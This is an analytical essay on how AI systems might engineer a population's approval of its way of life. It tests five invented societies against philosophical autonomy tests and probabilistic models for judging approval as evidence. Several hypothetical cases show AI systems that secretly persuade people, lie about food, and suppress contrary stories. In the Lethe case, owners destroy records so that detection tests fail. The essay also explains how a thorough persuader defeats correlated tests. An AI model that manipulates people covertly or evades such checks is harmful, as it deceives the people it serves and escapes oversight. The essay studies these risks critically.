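An AI system can also change what people want without arguing for anything. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give the example of YouTube's recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values, and argue that what people do partly shapes all of these.

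Recommendations affect what someone notices and therefore what she tries. People often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak, and repeated choices can become commitments that are hard to abandon. If a system recommends quiet evenings at home often enough, someone may come to think of herself as a person who dislikes going out. Kanwal and Tran also cite research suggesting that conditions early in life shape people's core values, which would make an AI system used since childhood especially influential. But the research they cite is mostly about influences other than AI, and their paper proposes a theory without testing it.

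Some experimental evidence suggests that people absorb an AI system's bias through repeated exposure. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and with practice their answers became almost unbiased. In 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about a third of the trials in which the AI's answer differed from theirs, and their judgments became more biased over time. However, the experiment only tested judgments of faces, which are very different from decisions about how to live.

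### From one opinion to a population's contentment

None of these studies followed people through months of conversation with an AI that was trying to make them content. Hackenburg and colleagues identify the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each conversation moves someone 10 points on a 100-point scale and that 40% of the effect remains a month later. If the effects simply added up, monthly conversations would eventually move her about 17 points. Daily conversations would move her more than 300 points, which is impossible, so the effects cannot add up indefinitely. Each conversation might instead only restore what had faded since the last one, and then she would never move more than 10 points. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

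Measured changes in single opinions are not evidence either way on whether anyone can engineer a whole population's contentment. People's contentment may be harder to change than their political opinions, because they have daily experience of their own lives but not of most political issues. Outside a paid study, they may also stop listening or hear from rival persuaders. On the other hand, the participants were adults who talked to an AI briefly and could then hear other views. A system that taught people from childhood and controlled most of what they read could have much more influence.

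An assessor who suspects that AI produced a population's approval needs evidence about that population. She could look for records of what the AI systems told people and what the systems' operators were trying to achieve. She could also compare heavy users with similar people who used the systems less, but she could not do this in a civilization where everyone had grown up with the systems.

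## Five invented societies put through every test

Suppose an assessor visits five societies with much the same way of life. In each, most people stay in the town where they were born, do the work their parents did and spend their evenings at home, and 90% of adults say they approve of this way of life. The societies differ in how their members came to approve of it, how well they live, and how much a visitor can find out. The societies and their figures are invented.

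| Society | How people came to approve | Living conditions | What the assessor can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forum | People and AI systems argued in public for years, on every side | Good | The library has all the debates |
| 2. Mirage | AI systems secretly persuaded them | Poor | The systems' records survive in an archive |
| 3. Garden | AI systems secretly persuaded them | Good | The systems' records survive in an archive |
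| 4. Covenant | Adults agreed beforehand to let AI systems make them content | Poor | The agreement is public |
| 5. Lethe | AI systems secretly persuaded them, and also changed how they reflect and what they think a good life is | Poor | No records survive |

In Forum and Garden, people have enough food, twelve years of schooling and good medical care, and usually live to about 80. In the other three societies, people eat too little to stay healthy, leave school at ten and die at about 55.

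The AI systems in Mirage and Garden teach children, choose what adults read and talk to everyone most days. They tell true stories about people who moved away and were lonely, and leave out the many who were happy. In Mirage, they also falsely tell people that their small rations are healthy. Nobody has shown that AI could persuade a whole population like this, since experiments have mostly measured changes in single opinions.

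Covenant sold thirty years of harvests to pay for a sea wall. Before rations fell, its adults voted unanimously to let AI systems make them mind hunger less and enjoy home more. The systems told them nothing false. The systems have since made the children content in the same way, and they explain the agreement to each child at twelve.

Lethe is named after the river of forgetfulness in Greek myth. Its AI systems taught people that hunger is honourable and that only children ask where their wishes come from. The systems' owners then destroyed the records and have since died. Lethe has no contact with other societies.

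### The verdicts

In the next table, "fail" means the test gives the assessor a reason to discount people's approval, and "pass" means it does not. "Split" means the result differs between people, versions of the test, or parts of the test.

| Society | Endorsement | Christman's test | Capabilities list | Positional check | Control, options and causes | Khader's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
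| Forum | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Mirage | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Garden | Pass | Split | Split | Split | Split | Pass |
| Covenant, adults who agreed | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Split | Pass |
| Covenant, people born since | Pass | Split | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Lethe | Pass | No verdict | Fail | Fail | Fail | No verdict |

AI systems helped to persuade people in Forum too, but openly, and people heard the replies. Nussbaum expects political judgments to be more reliable when the people making them are respected as equals, free from intimidation, able to learn about the world and secure against desperate want. Forum meets all these conditions.

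People in all five societies pass the endorsement test because they want to have the desires they have. Only Lethe's result is open to doubt. Its people approve of their desires at once and cannot think what would change their minds. That is enough to show they are not wantons, who have no view about their own desires, because Frankfurt does not require people to form such views carefully. Mirage would fail Dworkin's extra condition, which rules out deception, but to apply it the assessor has to investigate what influenced people.

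### Mirage and its archive

In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman (1991) adds a condition to his first test, that the person must have been in a position to reflect on the process that formed her desire. The test still depends mainly on whether she would have resisted that process. The assessor shows the archive to a sample of people in Mirage, and 85% say they would have resisted if they had known the systems were lying about their food. Without the archive, the assessor would probably have passed them, because the only history they could have considered was a happy childhood at home.

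The assessor needs only scales and a doctor to apply the capabilities list. Nussbaum anticipates a case like Mirage. She argues that even if someone could reliably adapt people to a very low standard of living, this would not settle what is good or right, because going without food matters whether or not people mind.

Most people in Mirage also say they are healthy, but a doctor's blood tests show that many are anaemic, and the oldest residents remember eating more. In Sen's example of a tossed coin, someone who has looked at the coin gets priority over someone who has not. Similarly, the doctor and the oldest residents in Mirage have evidence that the others lack.

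The systems' owners control how much people eat, and nobody can choose a better-fed life nearby. The lies are the kind of separate wrong that Enoch's test requires. Forty families who moved to Forum soon wanted its meals, which suggests that others would too, as Khader's third condition requires. If the owners fed everyone properly and no longer needed to lie about the food, Mirage would become Garden and most of these failures would disappear, although the secret persuasion would continue.

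### Covenant and consent given in advance

Christman accepts that people may expose themselves to influences that inhibit reflection, if they choose this autonomously and no such influence affects the choice. Covenant's adults chose while they were well fed and knew the terms. Christman also imagines a Tibetan monk who has meditated in one room for years and will never want to leave. If someone then chains the door, Christman thinks the monk is no less free, because the chains did not cause his wish to stay. Covenant's adults also stopped wanting large meals before rations fell. Unlike the monk, they changed because they expected a restriction. But Christman accepts deliberate changes of character, and theirs was deliberate, so they pass his test.

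Their failure on the capabilities list is more disputable. Someone who fasts still has the capability to be well nourished, and what the adults chose resembles a fast. But a person can end a fast by eating, whereas someone in Covenant who changed her mind would be unable to get enough food because the town has already sold the harvest. She lacks the capability now, whatever she once chose, so her contentment is no reason to refuse her food if some becomes available. Nussbaum cites the legal scholar Richard Posner, who came to think that satisfying preferences gives people's liberties too little protection, partly because it seemed to require enforcing contracts of self-enslavement.

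Covenant is also an awkward case for Nussbaum, who doubts that people who have had all the central capabilities would knowingly take them away from everyone. Covenant's adults did this with food, though only for thirty years. She could answer that they gave up food to protect their homes from the sea and still cared about food.

The adults pass the positional check because the systems changed how much they mind hunger but not what they notice. They say they are thin and tired, and their doctors agree. The tests of control, options and causes give different results. The adults pass Terlazzo's test because they had good alternatives when they agreed, and Enoch's because no injustice shaped their choice. They also pass Khader's, since their preference for the agreement formed under good conditions. But they fail Oshana's because they cannot change their circumstances now.

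The people born since then never agreed to the bargain they live under, and they have never had a better alternative. They know how the systems shaped them, and some are grateful while others resent it, so they get different results on Christman's test. Their cousins abroad want larger meals, so their acceptance of hunger would probably change in better conditions, as Khader's definition requires. An assessor who reports a single approval rate for Covenant hides the difference between them and the people who agreed, and each year a larger share of the approval comes from those who never did.

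### Lethe and the missing history

The assessor can show that people in Lethe are undernourished, but only because she comes from elsewhere. A doctor who grew up there would think their thinness normal and honourable. Nussbaum looks to agreement among people from many cultures to confirm her list, so Lethe's beliefs don't justify removing food from the list while other cultures disagree.

Christman holds that people are not autonomous in traits they acquired through conditioning so manipulative that they cannot reflect clearly on it. People in Lethe therefore lack autonomy in this respect, but the assessor cannot establish this because she has no history to show them and they would think the question childish. Quante explains that Christman's revised test lets an onlooker imagine the response instead. For Lethe, however, the assessor would have to imagine a person with different habits of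 reflection and different ideas of the good, whose response would reveal little about anyone who lives there. She should record no verdict, though a careless assessor would record a pass because nobody in Lethe repudiates anything.

The people of Lethe fail Oshana's test because they have never had good alternatives. The owners are dead, so nobody controls them in the way that concerns her.

Khader's method gives no clear result. The acceptance of hunger in Lethe meets her first two conditions, and a development worker could investigate the third by feeding one district well for five years. If people there came to prefer full meals, the third condition would be met. If they went on eating little, the worker could not tell whether this was their own preference or whether the systems had changed them too deeply for food to matter. Khader would also look for local values that support change,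 but the systems altered those values. The worker might still find one the systems left unchanged, for example if parents always give the baby enough to eat.

### Comparing the societies

All five societies pass the endorsement test, so it cannot help the assessor tell them apart. Christman's test separates Mirage from Forum, but Lethe shows that it detects engineered approval only if someone knows the history and people can still reflect on it. The owners of persuasive systems can therefore avoid a failing verdict by destroying their records and weakening people's ability to reflect.

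The capabilities list separates the hungry societies from the well-fed ones, but most of its items don't show why people approve. The positional check depends on finding someone with different evidence, such as a doctor, an old resident or a cousin abroad. If the same systems had persuaded every society on Earth for three generations, there might be nobody left who could say what other ways of life were like. Scales and blood tests would still show who was hungry, if someone thought to use them.

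Garden is harder to judge. When the assessor shows the archive to a sample, 80% say they would have resisted the persuasion, but only 15% want to give up their settled life. Most fail the 1991 test, which concerns how they came to love this life, but pass the revised test because they do not repudiate the life itself. Neither result is reliable, because Christman assumes that the adults being judged were not manipulated as children. He admits that this assumption is "highly artificial", and everyone in Garden was manipulated as a child.

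People in Garden describe their own health accurately. But they think 70% of people who move away are unhappy, while a survey of such people in neighbouring societies found that 20% were. This belief fails the positional check, although correcting it would not show that people are wrong to love their homes.

Nobody would stop a resident from leaving Garden, so she has much of the control that Oshana requires. But she has no say over what the systems show her. Whether she passes Terlazzo's test depends on whether she has ever seriously considered another life. Hiding the stories of happy travellers probably wronged her, which counts against her approval on Enoch's test unless she has since made that approval her own.

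Garden passes Khader's test because life there is consistent with basic flourishing. Khader could treat freedom from deception as part of basic flourishing, but she keeps her standard minimal. A development agency has little reason to work in Garden, but an assessor deciding how much weight to give its people's approval needs another test.

### Whether people in Garden can use practical reason

One item on the capabilities list, practical reason, is relevant to how people came to approve. Nussbaum (2020) says it includes "critical reflection about the planning of one's life" and requires liberty of conscience and religious observance. Garden's laws protect both, its schools teach logic, and nobody punishes dissent. The systems' owners could say that Garden's people fully have this capability.

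But Nussbaum also says that her notion of practical reason emphasizes critical thinking in a way that many actual lives do not. The assessor therefore has to find out whether people in Garden can reflect critically on the life the systems taught them to love, not only whether they have reasons for wanting it.

Suppose she gives 200 people in Garden and 200 in Forum a set of flawed arguments, half about farming and half in favour of staying in one's home town. The table shows what share of the flaws people find.

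| | Arguments about farming | Arguments for staying home |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 80% | 65% |
| Garden | 80% | 30% |

Both groups are less critical of arguments for the life they love, as most people are. But the difference is 15 points in Forum and 50 in Garden, which suggests that the systems weakened people's ability to reflect on this subject in particular. If people in Garden had also found 65%, the assessor could conclude that they reason as well as people in Forum and mainly lack evidence. Letting them read the stories the systems left out might then be enough, whereas a weakened ability to reflect would take longer to repair.

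This experiment is a procedural test, since the assessor examines how people reason without deciding whether they should stay at home. She needs this test or a similar one to apply the item on practical reason. The item on political control is easier to apply. People in Garden cannot vote on systems they have never heard of, so they lack control over an important part of their environment however well they reason.

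### Why each kind of test needs the other

The list also gets some of its support from procedures. Nussbaum says we would not conclude that property rights and access to employment are central goods unless women said so in fair conditions, and she calls a suitable procedure an "essential complement" to the list. If AI systems had already shaped what all those women wanted, their answers would give the list little support.

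Procedural tests in turn depend on ideas of the good. Khader concluded from development cases that nobody can identify adaptive preferences without such ideas. Nussbaum gives the example of SEWA, the Indian women's organization, whose members watched videos of women like themselves doing unfamiliar jobs and came to believe they could do them too. Women could also learn from videos to stay indoors or to think they were made for abuse. Nussbaum counts only the first change as progress because she values self-respect and economic independence, and she doubts that any purely formal test could distinguish the two changes.

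Being open about one's aims may be necessary for acceptable persuasion, but it does not show that what people learned was good for them. A proceduralist could point out that SEWA's viewers knew who had made the videos and why. Someone who preaches that women should be submissive can be equally open, however.

The same problem arises when researchers try to set limits on AI influence. Kanwal and Tran propose several, including reflective endorsement. An AI system meets this limit if people are not too dissatisfied with what happened, judging by the preferences they have at the end. The systems in Mirage, Garden and Lethe would all meet it, because they produced the preferences people use to judge them.

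Kanwal and Tran would also limit total influence. At each point in time, researchers would estimate how far people's preferences differ from what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The sum of these differences would have to stay within a fixed limit, and a separate limit would apply to the change at any one time.

Suppose people's average love of home, on a scale from 0 to 100, would have stayed at 50 without AI, but reaches 60, 75 and 90 in Garden over three decades. The total influence is 10 + 25 + 40 = 75. If the budget is 30, Garden's AI systems have exceeded it. But Forum's AI systems would exceed it too if they moved people equally far with good arguments. So would a system that taught oppressed people to stop accepting hunger, if it changed their minds enough.

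Kanwal and Tran recognize that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, and that someone must then decide which changes are improvements. They also discuss a proposal by Carroll and colleagues to allow only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences under consideration. This avoids choosing between preferences, but it would probably often lead to inaction.

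Their rule that AI systems should not increase people's factual errors works better here. It would count against Garden's systems if they had caused people to overestimate how many travellers are unhappy, and it requires no view about where people should live. An assessor can also measure hunger without a procedural test. Assessors most need both kinds of test when a system has changed people's values without causing factual errors, or when people may lack the ability to judge for themselves.

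### Whether to discount Garden's approval

One reason to discount Garden's 90% approval is that similar systems in Mirage produced the same figure for a life of hunger. If such systems can produce that figure whatever life people have, the assessor can learn almost nothing from it about whether Garden's way of life is good. Her evidence that people there are healthy and safe comes from doctors and mortality records rather than from the approval figure.

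People in Garden are also vulnerable. If the owners cut rations next year, the systems might keep approval at 90% while people grew thin, whereas people in Forum would complain. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference that an AI system has induced is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes with an informed and revisable commitment. It also holds that people should be able to refuse or leave, and to help govern the systems that structure their choices. People in Garden can leave but have no part in governing the systems. Counting their approval in full would also give other governments a reason to copy Garden's methods.

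The best argument against discounting starts with Forum's children. Their parents chose a settled life after years of debate, but the children learned to love it from parents who told some stories and left out others. An assessor who counts the children's approval cannot dismiss the approval of Garden's people merely because somebody selected what they heard. She can point out that Forum's children are free to look up the old debates, though few may do so.

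People in Garden also know from experience what their life is like, and 85% of the sample, after reading the archive, did not want to give it up. Nussbaum would count even a habituated preference for something on her list, so the persuasion is no reason to ignore them when they say they are glad to have their schools and clinics. But her rule does not similarly support their preference for staying at home.

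If the assessor sets aside the approval of the people in Garden, someone else's judgment has to replace it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers might bully people in the name of what their "real" selves want. Christman replies that this danger does not arise if autonomy requires only minimal consistency, because no outsider could know enough about a person's beliefs and desires to justify interfering. But AI systems that talk to everyone most days might gather enough information. An official who dismissed Garden's approval as engineered could then use the same systems to give people desires the official considered better.

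The case for discounting is stronger when the assessor uses the 90% figure as evidence. She should not cite it to recommend Garden's way of life to other societies, or to show that people consented to persuasion they knew nothing about. But people in Garden have good reasons to keep their homes and habits, so the case against discounting is stronger when the question is how they may live now. Nobody should take these away because the systems' owners behaved badly.

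The assessor should ask for the persuasion to stop, publish the archive along with the missing stories, and repeat the survey after people have had several years to consider them. The people's approval would then deserve considerably more weight, even if it were still 90%.

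## Combining the tests and setting the weight of approval

Garden's 90% approval deserved less weight than Forum's because similar AI systems had produced the same figure in a hungry society. Simple probability shows how much less, and how an assessor should change the weight as test results come in. All the figures about societies below are invented.

### What approval is worth as evidence

According to Sarch (2015), Hausman and McPherson argue that economists can treat people's preferences as good but fallible evidence of what makes their lives go well, even if satisfying those preferences is not itself what makes them go well. Sarch replies that nobody has yet shown preferences to be reliable enough. For approval of a society, reliability depends on how much more often people approve of good societies than of bad ones.

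Suppose people would approve of their society in 90% of good societies and 30% of bad ones, where "good" means good by the assessor's standard. The assessor visits a society that she thinks is equally likely to be good or bad. Out of 100 good societies and 100 bad ones, people would approve in 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. So if people in this society approve, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 90 in 120, or 75%.

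She could also divide 90% by 30% to get a *likelihood ratio* of 3, and multiply her starting odds by it. Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, which is again 75%. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) explains how doctors can update a diagnosis in the same way.

Now suppose that AI systems have engineered people's approval, so that they would approve in 95% of good societies and 95% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so approval neither raises nor lowers the chance that their society is good, which stays at 50%.

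Discovering that a society engineered approval might still count against it if bad societies do this more often than good ones. If 30% of bad societies and 10% of good ones engineered approval, the discovery would lower the chance that a society was good from 50% to 25%. But the assessor would need evidence for those two figures, and people's approval does not provide it.

Usually she only suspects engineering. Suppose she thinks the chance of it is 20%, whether the society is good or bad. The chance of approval is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 95% = 91% in a good society, and 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 95% = 43% in a bad one. Approval now raises the chance that the society is good to 91 in 134, or about 68%. It also raises the chance of engineering from 20% to 28%, because engineering makes approval more likely.

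The possibility of engineering weakens disapproval as evidence much less than it weakens approval. With no engineering, disapproval would lower the chance that a society was good from 50% to about 13%. With a 20% chance of engineering, it would lower that chance to about 14%. These figures assume that persuaders want approval, but someone could also engineer discontent.

Approval from more people may not be stronger evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury theorems* that anything that influences many votes at once can break this independence. They report that if each voter would be right 60% of the time alone, a large majority is no longer almost certain to be right once each voter has at least a one-in-six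 chance of following an opinion leader. When the leader is wrong, only the five-sixths who don't follow can be right, and 60% of five-sixths is half. In Garden, where the same systems talk to everyone, the approval of ten million people is hardly better evidence than the approval of a thousand.

### Requiring two tests to agree or acting on either

An assessor can use tests to replace her rough 20% with a better estimate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 societies are engineered, and a test flags 80% of those and 10% of the 900 ordinary ones. It then flags 80 societies correctly and 90 wrongly. Although the test is fairly accurate, most of its 170 flags are wrong because ordinary societies are so much more common.

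She could add another test that is equally accurate, and either require both to raise an alarm or act when one of them does.

| Rule | Engineered societies caught | Others wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one test | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Require both to agree | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Act on either | 96 | 171 | 36% |

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the formulas behind these figures. If both tests have to agree, the assessor multiplies their rates, so 80% of 80% is 64% and 10% of 10% is 1%. If she acts on either test, she misses only the engineered societies that both miss, which is 20% of 20%, or 4%.

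She can then work out how far to trust a society's approval.

| Test results | Chance of engineering before she hears approval | Chance that the society is good if it approves |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 10% | 71% |
| Neither raises an alarm | 0.5% | 75% |
| Only one raises an alarm | 16% | 69% |
| Both raise an alarm | 88% | 52% |

When the tests disagree, she ends up close to where she started. When both raise an alarm, approval tells her almost nothing.

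### When one persuader defeats several tests

These calculations assume the tests are independent, meaning that if one test misses an engineered society, the other is no more likely to miss it. Böttcher and colleagues note that medical researchers commonly make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers seldom report how much their tests depend on each other.

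The assumption of independence can be badly wrong. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) examined patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught nine of ten cancers. If the results had been independent, acting on a positive result from either test would have been expected to catch 99%. It caught 90%, because the second test missed the same cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but a tumour that doesn't bleed could easily be missed both times.

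A skilled persuader could have a similar effect. In Lethe, the same persuaders made both Christman's test and Khader's method inconclusive. Suppose that 15 of the 100 engineered societies are like Lethe and neither test detects them, while each test detects 80 of the other 85. Each test still detects 80% of all the engineered societies, but acting on a positive result from either test now catches about 85 societies instead of 96. The 15 missed societies include those with the most thorough persuaders.

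If the assessor doesn't know how far two tests depend on each other, she can still work out limits. If each test catches 80% of engineered societies, requiring a positive result from both catches between 60% and 80% of them, and acting on a positive result from either catches between 80% and 100%.

Tests are especially likely to fail together if they all rely on people noticing what has happened to them. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case in their main sample of Claude actually distorting a user's value judgments, but they could have detected one only if the user recognized the harm during the same conversation. Asking people whether they endorse their desires, showing them the history and deliberating with them all have this weakness to some degree. An assessor should therefore include evidence that the persuader could not easily reach, such as documents held abroad or the testimony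 of people who left before the systems arrived.

### The order of work

*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) shows that the order of two medical tests doesn't affect their combined accuracy, so it makes sense to begin with the cheaper and easier one. Doing them one at a time also saves work. If the assessor requires both tests to agree, she needs the second only for the 170 societies the first one flags, so she runs 1,170 tests instead of 2,000.

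But testing a blood sample for one thing doesn't change it for the next test, whereas once people have read an archive, she can no longer find out what they would have said without it. She should therefore record their present opinions before telling them anything. After that, a sensible order for the tests is conditions, history, endorsement and deliberation.

The assessor examines living conditions first, because hungry people need food whether or not anyone engineered their approval. This requires death registers, medical examinations and school records, along with figures from societies with similar resources for comparison.

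**History.** She has to know what influenced people before she can ask whether they accept that influence. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows what a good investigation requires. China introduced a new high-school politics curriculum between 2004 and 2010, partly to shape students' views. The researchers read government documents to find out which views the government wanted to encourage, compared the old and new textbooks to see what had changed, and then surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University.

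Provinces adopted the curriculum in different years, so the researchers could compare changes between school years in provinces that had switched with changes in provinces that had not. As a hypothetical example, if trust in officials rose by 10 points between two school years where the textbooks changed and by 4 points where they didn't, the new books would account for about 6 points. This method controls for lasting differences between provinces and for changes that affected the whole country.

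The new curriculum made students trust officials more, regard China as more democratic and feel more sceptical of free markets, all as the government intended. This is good evidence that rulers can sometimes instil attitudes on purpose, which Elster doubted. But the curriculum had no statistically significant effect on students' sense of national identity, and their support for environmental protection moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. An assessor who finds a plan to engineer approval must still check whether it worked.

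The endorsement test is a quick first check for one person but a poor one for a population, since people in engineered societies pass it too. Their endorsement is more informative once they have seen the evidence their persuaders withheld.

However, people given access to information may not look at it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) randomly chose some of 1,800 university students in Beijing to receive free tools for getting around internet censorship for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered the tools never used them, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Students who were also encouraged to visit such sites for four months kept reading them afterwards, and became more sceptical of the government and less satisfied with its performance. Across all the outcomes the researchers measured, access and encouragement together moved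 the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

If an assessor only puts Garden's archive in the library, approval may stay the same simply because nobody reads it. She should compare people who have no access yet, people who have access, and people who have both access and a reason to read, such as paid time off work. The material should include good arguments for staying at home as well as the missing stories. Otherwise she will be selecting evidence, as the systems did.

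She also shouldn't assume that outside information will lower approval. *Opium for the Masses* (2017) reports that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its regime.

Deliberation comes last because it is slow and can change what people think. The assessor needs a record of everyone's views before and after the discussions. For comparison, she could give similar towns the same information but hold their meetings a year later. If opinions change only in the towns that have already met, the discussions changed them. She should then check whether different discussion leaders get different results.

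### Weighing the two errors

The assessor may override approval that was real or trust approval that someone manufactured. Nixon and colleagues offer a rule for choosing between such risks that does not require putting a value on every harm. If *p* is the chance that action is warranted, acting makes sense when wrongly failing to act would be more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as wrongly acting. Their example is a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would be worthwhile only if failing to treat her wrongly were more than about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it is, so they would wait.

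Suppose a society votes to keep its AI systems for another ten years. The assessor can accept the result, or publish the records and ask people to vote again in a year. Here *p* is the chance that someone engineered the result.

- If neither of the two independent tests raised an alarm, this chance is about 0.9% after the vote. Accepting a manufactured result would have to be about 115 times as bad as repeating a genuine vote.
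- If only one test raised an alarm, the chance is 24%, and accepting a manufactured result would have to be only about three times as bad. Ten more years of secret persuasion could easily be three times as bad as a year's delay and some resentment, so the assessor should ask for another vote.
- If both raised an alarm, the chance is 92%. She should ask for another vote unless repeating a genuine one would be more than 11 times as bad as accepting a manufactured result.

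An official who wants to force people to give up their way of life needs to know the chance that it is bad, not the chance that someone engineered their approval of it. Even when both tests indicate a problem, that chance is only 48%. Forcing people to change would therefore make sense only if leaving a bad way of life alone were worse than destroying a good one. Usually it is not, since people can leave a bad way of life later but may be unable to rebuild a good one. Researchers' experience with disability also suggests that outsiders are too quick to think a life bad.

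An assessor can reasonably act on either test alone when the action is minor and reversible, such as opening an archive. Before taking drastic action, the assessor should require agreement between tests that are unlikely to fail together, and separate evidence that people are living badly.

### Claims that do not depend on evidence

The model treats approval only as evidence of whether a society is good. People may also have a right to a say in how they live, even if an assessor can learn nothing from their choices. A likelihood ratio of 1 therefore doesn't justify taking away anyone's vote, although it is a reason not to cite a vote as proof that a policy is good.

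International law on disability makes a similar distinction. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities holds in *General comment No. 1* (2014) that states may not deny people legal standing because they have poor decision-making skills or because their decisions seem likely to turn out badly. It also rejects taking away people's right to decide because they fail a test of whether they can understand and weigh the relevant information. One of its reasons is that anyone using such a test presumes to measure accurately how a person's mind works.

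The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities does recognize undue influence, and lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of it. It requires states to protect people from this influence while respecting their wishes, including their right "to take risks and make mistakes". Its comment concerns disabled people and those who support them, not whole populations, but the same approach would suit Garden. Even if the 90% figure shows little, the people of Garden would still be entitled to vote on what happens to their towns.
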